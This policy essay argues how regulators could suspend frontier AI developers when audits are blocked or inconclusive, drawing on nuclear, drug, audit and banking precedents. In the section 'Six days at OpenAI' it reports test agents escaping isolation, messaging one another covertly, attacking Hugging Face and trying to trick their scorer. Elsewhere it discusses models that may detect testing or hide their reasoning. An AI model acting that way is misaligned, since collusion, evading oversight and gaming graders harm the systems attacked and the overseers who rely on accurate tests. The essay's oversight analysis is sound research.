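On 9 February the Agency formally requested access. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent, and asked for a new report within a month. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, and four days later it said it could not receive inspectors.

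The Board's resolution of 1 April contains two separate findings, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The first was that North Korea was in non-compliance because it had denied the access its agreement required. The second was that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board reported both findings to the Security Council, which adopted a resolution on the matter on 11 May (UN Security Council, 1993).

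The IAEA voted to suspend technical aid to North Korea on 10 June 1994, more than fourteen months after the two findings. The Independent noted that medical help was exempt. The IAEA (1994) reported that it had held no consultations with North Korea since September 1993 and still lacked the access it had asked for. Whitaker (1994), in *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea*, reported that North Korea responded to the vote immediately by saying it would ask the last two inspectors in the country to leave. North Korea left the agency as of 13 June, according to the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994).

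By then, some of the evidence may have been lost for good. Hans Blix, the Agency's head, had concluded that inspectors had lost the chance to measure the reactor's fuel rods later, and so could not confirm that nothing had been diverted. North Korea called this a "hasty conclusion" in a letter that its ambassador, Pak (1994), forwarded to the Security Council. AI developers could destroy evidence just as permanently by deleting logs or old versions of a model, so a duty to preserve both would have to apply before any dispute began.

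North Korea is a precedent for acting without proof of the worst suspicion, but a weak one for suspending a developer that cooperates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) knew which samples it needed but could not verify because North Korea had denied it access. North Korea responded to the suspension by leaving the IAEA and threatening to expel the last inspectors, which would have left the IAEA knowing even less. A government has far more power over a company on its own territory than the IAEA had over North Korea, but a suspended developer might lose the engineers who could explain its systems to an auditor.

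### The argument for suspending without proof

The argument that inability to verify should be a ground for suspension takes its central idea from paragraph 19, that the authorities can act on what they cannot confirm. The argument has five premises.

1. Some frontier models could cause severe harm, so their developers must have certain safeguards in place.
2. A developer may train, use or sell such a model only while it can show that the safeguards work.
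3. The developer's word is not enough to show this, so an independent auditor has to confirm it.
4. The auditor can no longer confirm it, and no other evidence fills the gap.
5. Running the model unchecked for a time risks more harm than stopping it for a time.

If all five are true, access should stop until somebody can check again.

The first premise is hard to deny for the most capable models. According to OpenAI, if Astra has suitable tools and access, it can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them, with nobody directing it at every stage. The third premise is also fairly secure, since a developer has an obvious interest in a favourable answer. The fourth needs care because GPT-5.6 Sol would not have satisfied it for the risk of automated AI research. METR had other grounds for its conclusion after its main measurement failed.

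Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Authorities can take many products off the market only after showing that they are dangerous. States accepted a different arrangement when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carlson says that if a state fails to declare nuclear material, the presumption is that this may be part of a diversion strategy, and the state has to satisfy the Agency that it is not. AI developers have made no comparable commitment to governments, so a law would have to impose the burden. The burden would be easier to justify for a model that can break into well-protected systems than for one that drafts emails.

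The fifth premise depends on how much harm stopping would do, and that rises sharply once hospitals and other customers rely on the model. The argument is therefore strongest before release and when a model first goes into internal use. It is much weaker for suspending a model that has been in wide use for a year without serious trouble, unless the auditor can no longer verify something new, such as the model's behaviour after an update.

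### A developer that did everything asked of it

Suppose a developer keeps complete logs, gives the auditor full access, pays for extra tests and reports problems it finds itself. In January, the auditor concludes that the developer's model cannot carry out a long cyberattack without human help. By June, a new version completes every task in the auditor's test suite. Its written reasoning has become too sparse to show whether it recognises when it is being tested, and the auditor reports that it can no longer judge the risk.

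None of the five premises depends on fault, so the argument still applies. A developer's helpfulness does not make a model safer when nobody can measure it. If a regulator suspended the model, it would be as a precaution, and it would be wrong to fine the company or describe it as non-compliant.

Tests that are too easy for one developer's model will soon be too easy for its rivals' models. If the regulator consistently suspended access whenever an auditor could no longer verify a model, it could stop every frontier developer at about the same time, in effect a general pause that no legislature had voted for. If it suspended only the developer whose auditor had admitted it could no longer verify the model, other developers would learn to avoid candid auditors.

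Developers might also look less hard for problems. OpenAI measured Astra's loss of monitorability and published the result. METR had earlier praised the company for sharing information about internal incidents and for not training its models against their chain of thought, since such training could lead the models to conceal their intentions. If publishing a result like Astra's led straight to a suspension, developers would have a reason to stop running the tests. This is probably the most serious practical objection to the rule, and a legal duty to run the tests would only partly answer it, because a developer could run them badly.

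A regulator could consider how much control the developer had. A company that chose a design knowing it would hide more of the model's reasoning accepted some risk that auditors could not check the result. The company has a much better case for leniency if every practical design had the same drawback. The regulator could ask about the choice of design before training starts, when it is still fairly easy to change.

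The nuclear rules also cover cases where a state has a good reason to limit inspectors' access temporarily, such as a major safety problem. The state and the Agency must then promptly arrange another way for the Agency to do its job. Carlson reserves the term "refusal of cooperation" for a state that makes no good-faith effort to find alternatives. No state had invoked the provision by 2022, so there is no record of how well it works.

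When an auditor cannot predict what a model would do, the AI developer could instead provide evidence that the model is confined. The United Nations brief considers the amount of compute, the location of chips and compliance with safety protocols to be verifiable now or soon. The auditor might still confirm, for example, that the model runs on a fixed set of machines, without an internet connection, for fifty named researchers. This would restrict access while letting people continue to study the model, which they need to do to develop better tests.

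### If no test exists

Putting the burden of proof on the developer causes another problem when nobody knows how to meet it. Suppose the regulator will lift a suspension once the developer shows that its model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this problem. The suspension would last until somebody did, which might take years, so it would effectively be a revocation. The developer could do little to shorten it and would have little reason to keep cooperating.

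Carlson argues that a standard of proof the Agency could never meet would not serve the purpose of inspections. By the same reasoning, if no developer could meet a condition, failing to meet it is no evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

A supporter of the rule can reply that a sufficiently dangerous model should stay off until someone can show that it is under control. That is a reasonable position for a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people, but it changes the fifth premise, which compared a temporary stop with a temporary risk. An indefinite stop does far more harm, and defending it takes evidence about the danger itself, such as what the model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. An indefinite stop also prohibits a type of model, and a legislature should make that decision openly instead of letting it follow from an auditor's inconclusive report.

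The developer and the regulator could instead share the burden. The developer would have to hand over all existing relevant evidence, preserve its records and help pay for new tests, but it would not have to produce a proof that nobody knows how to construct. The regulator could impose a restriction or a short suspension while the auditor looked for other evidence. When that period ended, the regulator would have to either name evidence that could still settle the question or show that the danger justified any further measure. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding for each renewal would have a similar effect, but the Act's emergency power does not cover an inability to verify.

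Under a rule like this, North Korea would still have faced a suspension, because the Agency had told it which two sites inspectors needed to sample. A cooperative developer would be entitled to an equally specific request. If the regulator could not make one, it would have to let the model run or show why running it was too dangerous.

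## When the auditor is blocked

Withholding information from an auditor counts as obstruction only if a law or contract entitles the auditor to see it. If a contract gives the auditor access to the logs of only one of a developer's five data centres, and no law requires more, the developer can withhold the other logs without obstructing the audit, even if the auditor wants to see them.

That condition matters because outside access to frontier developers has so far been almost entirely voluntary. In the two best-documented AI cases, both at OpenAI, the auditors accepted most of the limits before they started, so those limits were not strictly obstruction, even where they had the same effect. No frontier developer seems to have lost compute or model access for blocking an auditor, and the clearest precedents come from medicines and the stock market.

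### From refusal to retaliation

A developer can obstruct an auditor in ways that are harder to recognise than a flat refusal. The table applies six kinds of obstruction to the earlier example, in which 140 people could open a model's weights instead of the promised thirty. In each case, we assume the auditor has a right to the evidence.

| Act | What it could look like | What the auditor can still do |
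|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The developer will not hand over the server logs | Very little, unless other records show who had access |
| Delay | The logs arrive two months late | Reach a conclusion about a situation that may have changed |
| Narrowed scope | The developer provides the logs of one server out of five | Reach a conclusion about that server |
| Vetted interviews | Managers choose which administrators the auditor meets | Compare what those administrators say with the logs |
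| Redaction | The developer deletes the number of accounts from the published report | Know the answer, but not show it to the public |
| Retaliation | An administrator who mentioned the extra accounts loses her job | Continue, with colleagues who now say less |

How serious each act is depends on how much evidence the auditor loses and whether it can get the evidence later. A two-week delay does little harm if the developer keeps the logs, but a lot of harm if its servers overwrite them every ten days. Delay also does more harm in AI than in most industries. If major releases come about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, a developer that stalls for two months uses up more than half the time in which the finding would describe its newest model.

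Redaction mainly affects the people who read the report. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams before it could publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers may need to check for trade secrets, but a communications team has a less obvious reason to approve a safety finding. The arrangement was still better than some earlier ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI developers, that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI much of the choice over what to report.

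Retaliation is probably the worst of the six over the long run. An auditor that receives half a log can see that the rest is missing, but it can't tell how often employees decided not to talk because they were afraid.

### Limits a developer can defend

Some refusals are reasonable. Goyal and colleagues say companies resist access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal information. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and divorces, and they have not agreed to let an auditor read those conversations. A developer's training methods may be worth billions to a rival that later hires the auditor's staff. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably for this reason.

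The strongest reason to refuse access is the security of the weights, because every additional copy or account gives a thief another chance to steal them. In the example, giving twelve auditors their own accounts would raise the total from 140 to 152. But a developer could use the same argument against almost any request. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have extracted training data from models, and imitated them, with no more access than an ordinary paying customer has. Since all access carries some risk, the existence of a risk isn't enough to justify a refusal.

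A better test is whether the developer offers another way to answer the same question. A developer that withholds patients' conversations but runs the auditor's search and returns the counts is protecting the patients, while one that only says "confidential" and offers nothing is probably protecting itself. Goyal and colleagues suggest a bargain in which the developer provides more data or computing power where it cannot open up the model. This may not work if the developer is dishonest. In their own experiment with such a developer, extra queries were useless to an auditor who saw only final answers.

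The usual compromise is a secure room in the developer's building, where the auditor reads sensitive material on the developer's machines and can take notes out only after a check. This works well for logs and source code, but the developer may be able to watch what the auditor opens and so learn what the auditor will ask next.

Secure computation can reduce that problem for tests. It runs a program on two parties' data without showing either party the other's. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes its use for a confidential biosecurity benchmark, where the computation itself took just over a minute. The same report quotes researchers at Google DeepMind on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer cannot train its model to pass a test it cannot see, and the evaluator never receives weights that it could leak. Interviews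 and board minutes would still need another solution.

If the two sides cannot agree whether a document is secret, a neutral referee could read it and decide. American judges do this by examining disputed papers in private or appointing a "special master" to review them. For an AI audit, the referee could order the developer to hand over the document in full, in part or as a summary. The regulator should name the referee before any dispute arises and set a deadline of perhaps ten days, so that the procedure does not add a long delay. The developer would have to preserve the document in the meantime. One more person would learn the secret, but that seems acceptable if it produces a decision that binds both sides.

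### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. About a third of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The attackers seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

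Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another safety research group. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
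7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The two sides left out whether the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. A regulator deciding on a suspension would have wanted the omitted questions answered first, because they bear on whether the same thing could happen again.

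Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back for two more two-day visits after they reported gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and ended with about 1,300. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI raised their rate limit for using its models tenfold. It also gave them free credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth, but METR took no payment.

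The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited what the auditor could investigate.

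The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had run the other 5 per cent or so of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but doubted they would have noticed one.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report, and removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. A developer that has behaved well loses nothing from such a statement, and the absence of one would be a warning to readers.

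The investigators also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledge that this pressure, which was not written into any contract, affected their judgement when drafting and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR depended on OpenAI for access, much as pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for fees, and access may be just as valuable to a research group. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure.

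According to The Decoder, METR had argued for a much broader inquiry, in which investigators could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work. That might take weeks or months. METR accepted that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner, and this one did. Answering the broader questions may require the legal power to compel disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order the company to produce documents, which the three investigators could not do.

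### The embedded assessments of November 2026

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded assessors and to give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects whom they may interview; two public reports |
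| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

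Apollo will see training data, monitoring records and unreleased models, and some of this access is new and valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

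The interview rules are tighter. Apollo can suggest interviewees, but OpenAI chooses them. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it hard for employees to raise concerns in private. Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, says Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

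Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it found that such a model deceives its users, the public would not hear of it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access or redactions. Transluce calls the committee independent. Sending disputes there is better than leaving them to the managers under review, but the committee still belongs to the organisation being assessed, and a regulator or an outside referee would be more clearly neutral.

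Critics compared these terms with the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a company with a say over what assessors examine should not call the result independent. METR's part is also narrower than the alignment assessment it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

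Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had set a higher standard, arguing that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo now describes the pilot as a first step.

Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is probably the most important objection for an audit-based suspension. The assessments are research into how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them, so they could reveal a serious danger but are unlikely to produce a finding of non-compliance.

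OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during outside safety work. The published accounts do not establish whether this was retaliation or a fair response to a real breach. Either way, if an assessor asks an employee for help in December, the employee is likely to think about the firings before answering. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly withdrawing.

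OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. This is a fair defence of a first phase, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

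OpenAI has not obstructed anyone under the definition used here, because a chief executive's public pledge gives an assessor no enforceable right. OpenAI would be obstructing if it broke the terms it signed, for instance by citing security to hide a bad test result from Apollo. Apollo might never find out, since it would first have to know the result existed. A right to see a complete index of tests, even without their contents, would help Apollo notice that a result was being withheld.

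### What silence implies

A regulator might not need to see the withheld evidence if it could infer its contents. Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, each give an argument for doing so. In both, a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie. If buyers think clearly, every seller except the one with the worst product will prove how good its product is.

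Suppose developers' true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and at first only those above 60 publish. Customers then assume that a developer that doesn't publish scores 30 on average, so every developer above 30 does better by publishing. Once they have all published, the rest average 15, and those above 15 want to publish too. In general, if every developer above some score *t* publishes, customers assume the rest average *t*/2, and those between *t*/2 and *t* gain by publishing. The process stops only when *t* is zero.

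The argument depends on disclosure doing the developer no harm. If publishing does harm equivalent to losing 30 points, perhaps by revealing trade secrets, a developer with a score of *t* compares *t* − 30 with *t*/2. The two are equal at 60, so every developer below 60 stays silent, including some that are fairly safe.

It also depends on everyone knowing that the evidence exists. Suppose 25 of 100 developers have no evidence to show, through no fault of their own, and their average score is 50. Among the other 75, those scoring below about 33 can stay silent and pass for developers with no evidence. There are 25 of them, averaging 17, so the silent group averages 33, and nobody above that level wants to join it. A third of the developers that have evidence can therefore withhold it without being identified, and the 25 that have none are assumed to average 33 instead of 50.

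Finally, somebody has to draw the inference and act on it. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). Even customers who are suspicious of a frontier developer may have no better alternative.

Regulators can do something about each of these failures. Secure rooms make disclosure less risky for the developer. A legal duty to keep logs makes it much harder to claim that none exist. A regulator, unlike most customers, can be required to treat a developer's silence as evidence of a problem. The regulator should do this only after making a specific request, hearing the developer's explanation and offering a safer way to comply.

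Even then, the inference is better evidence that a breach occurred than of how large it was. If the developer will not produce its logs, it is reasonable to presume that more than thirty people could open the weights, but not to conclude whether the true number was 31 or 3,000. The presumption may be enough for a finding of non-compliance, but it is weak support for a claim that catastrophe is imminent. The inference also fails completely when a third party, such as a government, has forbidden the developer to speak.

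### Medicines from a closed factory

American drug law makes a version of this inference a rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the US market. Under a 2012 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, if the owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let the inspectors in, the drugs made or held there count as adulterated, even if nobody has shown that anything is wrong with them.

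Refusing an inspector was already illegal before 2012, but the amendment made drugs from a factory that refuses inspection count as adulterated. This makes it much harder for a company to accept a penalty and keep selling, because shipping an adulterated drug between states is illegal and the FDA can ask a court to seize it or stop its sale. Drugs from foreign factories are even easier to stop, since the FDA can refuse them at the border. The EU AI Act, by contrast, provides for a fine when a company denies access to a model but does not automatically bar the model's sale.

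The FDA has published guidance on what counts as blocking an inspection. A company may not leave an inspector waiting in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the records or people needed for the inspection, but it may keep the inspector out of a sterile area until they put on the required protective clothing. The test is, in effect, whether the company has a reasonable explanation. That test is also workable when a developer wants an auditor to use a secure room.

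This precedent comes from government inspection, and a private auditor would need a statute to have a similar effect. The sanction is also less automatic than the wording suggests, because officials still decide whether to seize a product or go to court. They have sometimes exempted medicines from import bans imposed on other grounds when patients might otherwise run short. A regulator would be tempted to make a similar exception for a model that hospitals use.

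An AI version of the rule would have to specify which models it covers. The drug rule covers whatever a company made or held at the site where it blocked inspectors. But a developer may train a model in one data centre, store its weights in a second and serve customers from ten more. Under a site-based rule, blocking an auditor from one building could therefore affect every model the company has, or none of the important ones. A more sensible rule would apply to the models that the missing evidence concerns.

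### When a government does the blocking

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have their accounts audited, and a US body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the board from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. American investors therefore relied on audits that US regulators could not fully check.

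Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020. Each year, the Securities and Exchange Commission uses companies' annual reports to identify those whose audit firm the Board cannot fully inspect because a foreign authority prevents it. The Act originally required the Commission to ban trading in a company's shares, on US exchanges and over the counter, after three such years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

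On 16 December 2021, the Board determined that it could not completely inspect firms based in mainland China or Hong Kong. The Commission began naming companies in March 2022 and had named more than 150 by the end of the year. Under the original three-year timeline, the first bans would have come in 2024.

In August 2022, the Board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities. The agreement gave it sole discretion over which firms and audits to inspect, full access to unredacted audit papers, and the right to interview everyone involved. These terms addressed narrowed scope, redaction and vetted interviews. Inspectors could view a few sensitive items, such as personal data, but not take them away, much as in a secure room.

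The Board tested the agreement by sending more than thirty staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. It withdrew its determinations on 15 December 2022, before any company had lost its listing under the Act. The inspection results, published the following May, showed that in seven of the eight audits the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The lack of access had been hiding poor work, as Grossman and Milgrom would have predicted, although the Board noted that such results are not unusual in its first inspections of a country's firms.

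The threat probably worked because Beijing had something to lose and knew when it would lose it. The law set the timetable, so Chinese officials could not expect to talk an American regulator out of it, and three years left enough time to negotiate. North Korea stood to lose only technical aid, which was worth little to it compared with hiding what inspectors might have found.

The success was incomplete. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their audit papers may have been among the most sensitive, and a company that leaves no longer has a reason to open them to American inspectors. The agreement is also only one case, and China had several other reasons at the time to reassure foreign investors.

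The Act punishes companies for their government's decision. That is unfair to them, but it gives them a reason to lobby that government, which is the only party that can solve the problem. The same approach would work on a foreign developer that depends on American chips or customers. US export controls already put similar pressure on foreign buyers whose governments prevent official checks. A developer with its own chips and a large home market could ignore the pressure.

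The same threat is unlikely to work when the government that would order the suspension is also the one blocking the auditor. Suppose a US intelligence agency uses a frontier model for secret work and forbids the developer to show the auditor how. The Commerce Department is unlikely to suspend a model that another part of the government wants to keep using. An auditor with a security clearance might be able to examine the work and report to a committee of Congress. Without such an arrangement, the auditor can at most state publicly that it has been barred from part of the company, if the law allows that.

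## How a trigger is designed

After an auditor reports a breach or a blocked audit, every remaining decision takes time, and the developer's lawyers can prolong each one. A trigger settles some of those decisions in advance, before anyone knows which developer they will affect. Its designers have to choose which finding starts the process, whether suspension is automatic, who decides if it isn't, how long the developer has to fix the fault, how much access to suspend, and how to suspend it without causing new harm.

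The evidence on these choices comes from American bank supervision, export controls, and website security, which already use triggers that can cut a company off.

### Which result starts the process

The clearest trigger is a numerical limit. If the limit is thirty people with access to the weights and an auditor finds 140, there is little to dispute. But a developer can meet a numerical limit without improving security. If twenty employees share one login, for example, the number of accounts falls but security gets worse. A test based on judgement, such as whether security is adequate, is harder to manipulate but much easier to dispute. Designers can combine the two by opening a case when a numerical limit is crossed and then using judgement to decide what happens next.

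The first step should also depend on the result. BIS, the US export-control bureau, sends officers abroad to check that buyers of American goods are using them as they said they would. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the three ratings an officer can recommend. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs it is not, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. After an unfavourable rating, staff are supposed to open an investigation. After an unverified rating, they put the buyer on an internal watch list and may nominate it for a public one.

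The unverified rating covers both a buyer who refuses to let the officer in and one whose goods the officer could not trace. An AI scheme would need a separate rating for each case.

Besides periodic audits, Brundage and colleagues want reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident. A release is not evidence of a breach, so it should not trigger a suspension by itself, but it is a good reason for another review.

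### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. Suppose 10 per cent of frontier developers have a serious breach at any given time. An auditor examines whether a developer's safeguards against misuse work. If there is a serious breach, the auditor reports an adverse finding 80 per cent of the time. If there is no serious breach, the auditor mistakenly reports an adverse finding 10 per cent of the time.

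Out of 1,000 developers, 100 have a breach, and 80 of those receive an adverse finding. Of the 900 sound ones, 90 also receive one. That makes 170 adverse findings, of which 80 are correct, so the chance of a breach after an adverse finding is 47 per cent. Even this fairly good auditor is wrong slightly more often than right when it reports a problem, because sound developers are so much more common. (A simple count from a reliable log would be wrong much less often.)

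Suppose that a separate audit checks something harder to establish, whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This audit is inconclusive for 50 per cent of developers with a breach and 10 per cent of those without one. If 100 of 1,000 developers have a breach, the audit is inconclusive for 50 of them and for 90 of the other 900, so the chance of a breach after an inconclusive result is 50 in 140, or 36 per cent. The audit has to be separate because a single audit couldn't return an adverse finding for 80 per cent of developers with a breach and an inconclusive result for another 50 per cent.

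In general, if *p* is the chance of a breach before the audit, *a* is how often a result occurs when there is a breach, and *b* is how often it occurs when there is none, the chance afterwards is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

An inconclusive result is evidence of a breach only if it is more likely when a developer is in breach than when it is not. That might be true if developers with something to hide keep worse records. If the tests fail equally often for everyone, because models have become too capable for them, the chance of a breach stays at 10 per cent, although the regulator might still worry about the model.

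The regulator also needs to compare the harm each option causes with the harm it prevents. Suppose a full suspension causes society 10 units of harm, whether or not there is a breach, and prevents 25 units if there is one. A restriction causes 3 and prevents 9. If *q* is the chance of a breach after the audit, the expected net benefit is 25*q* − 10 for a suspension, 9*q* − 3 for a restriction, and zero for doing nothing.

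A restriction is better than doing nothing when 9*q* > 3, which means *q* is above about 33 per cent. A suspension is better than a restriction when 25*q* − 10 > 9*q* − 3, which simplifies to 16*q* > 7, so *q* has to be above about 44 per cent. The regulator should therefore do nothing when *q* is below 33 per cent, restrict access when it is between 33 and 44 per cent, and suspend access when it is higher.

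| Situation | Chance of a breach | Net benefit of restricting | Net benefit of suspending | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit yet | 10 per cent | −2.1 | −7.5 | Do nothing |
| Inconclusive result | 36 per cent | 0.2 | −1.1 | Restrict |
| Adverse finding | 47 per cent | 1.2 | 1.8 | Suspend |

The margins are thin, and changing the assumed share of developers with a serious breach before the audit can reverse the result, even if the auditor is equally accurate. If the share is 5 per cent, the chance of a serious breach is 30 per cent after an adverse finding and 21 per cent after an inconclusive result, so the regulator should do nothing in either case. If the share is 20 per cent, the chances are 67 and 56 per cent, and the regulator should suspend access in both cases.

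Nobody knows the starting figure for frontier developers, but a law that attaches a fixed measure to each kind of result relies on one, usually without stating it. A regulator could at least state its estimate, and lower it for a developer that has passed several audits.

It could also commission a second safeguards audit from another auditor. If the second auditor's errors are independent of the first's, another adverse finding would raise the chance that the first was correct from 47 to 88 per cent, while a clean result would lower it to 16 per cent. Either result would make the choice much easier. It could restrict access during the weeks the second audit takes.

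### Automatic or decided

The main argument for an automatic trigger is that officials put off unpleasant decisions. In the 1980s, American bank regulators often let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, a practice called forbearance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases. GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of them. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available, but regulators may have chosen those measures for banks they thought they could save.

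Congress responded in 1991 with a procedure called prompt corrective action. Balla, Fessenden and colleagues (2015), in *Did Banking Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, say it was meant to move beyond forbearance. The trigger is the bank's capital, roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold everything and paid its debts. The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital relative to their assets. An undercapitalised bank normally has 45 days to submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and it cannot grow freely in the meantime. Its regulator typically sends it a letter listing the steps it must take, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

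When a bank's tangible equity is 2 per cent of its assets or less, the lowest level on the scale, the regulator generally has 90 days to hand the bank to a receiver or conservator. This is one of the most automatic rules in financial regulation, but the regulator can still choose another course if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees that it would work better.

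The results have been disappointing. More than 300 banks and other insured institutions failed between 2007 and mid-2011, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at almost $60 billion. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reports GAO's finding that every failed bank that had been through the procedure still caused a loss. The losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not.

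Balla, Mazur and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses*, compared small banks in the crises of 1986–92 and 2007–13, before and after the reform. They found that the failure rate fell from about 7.6 to 5.7 per cent, even though the banks had moved into riskier lending and the economic shocks were worse. But losses on the banks that did fail were higher. Banks held more capital by the second crisis, which probably explains part of the fall in failures. The comparison can't show what would have happened without the procedure.

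One likely reason for the losses is that capital falls late. Bad loans and poor management showed up well before capital reached the trigger, according to American Banker, and the agencies were sometimes slow to act on them. A bank also has some control over its reported capital, because it can delay admitting that a loan has gone bad. Balla and colleagues found that interest a bank had recorded but not yet received predicted both failure and larger losses, as one would expect if some banks were counting on interest that borrowers would never pay. The Richmond Fed says the limits of such accounting triggers may explain the larger losses. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, which also suggests that the weakness lay in what the rule measured.

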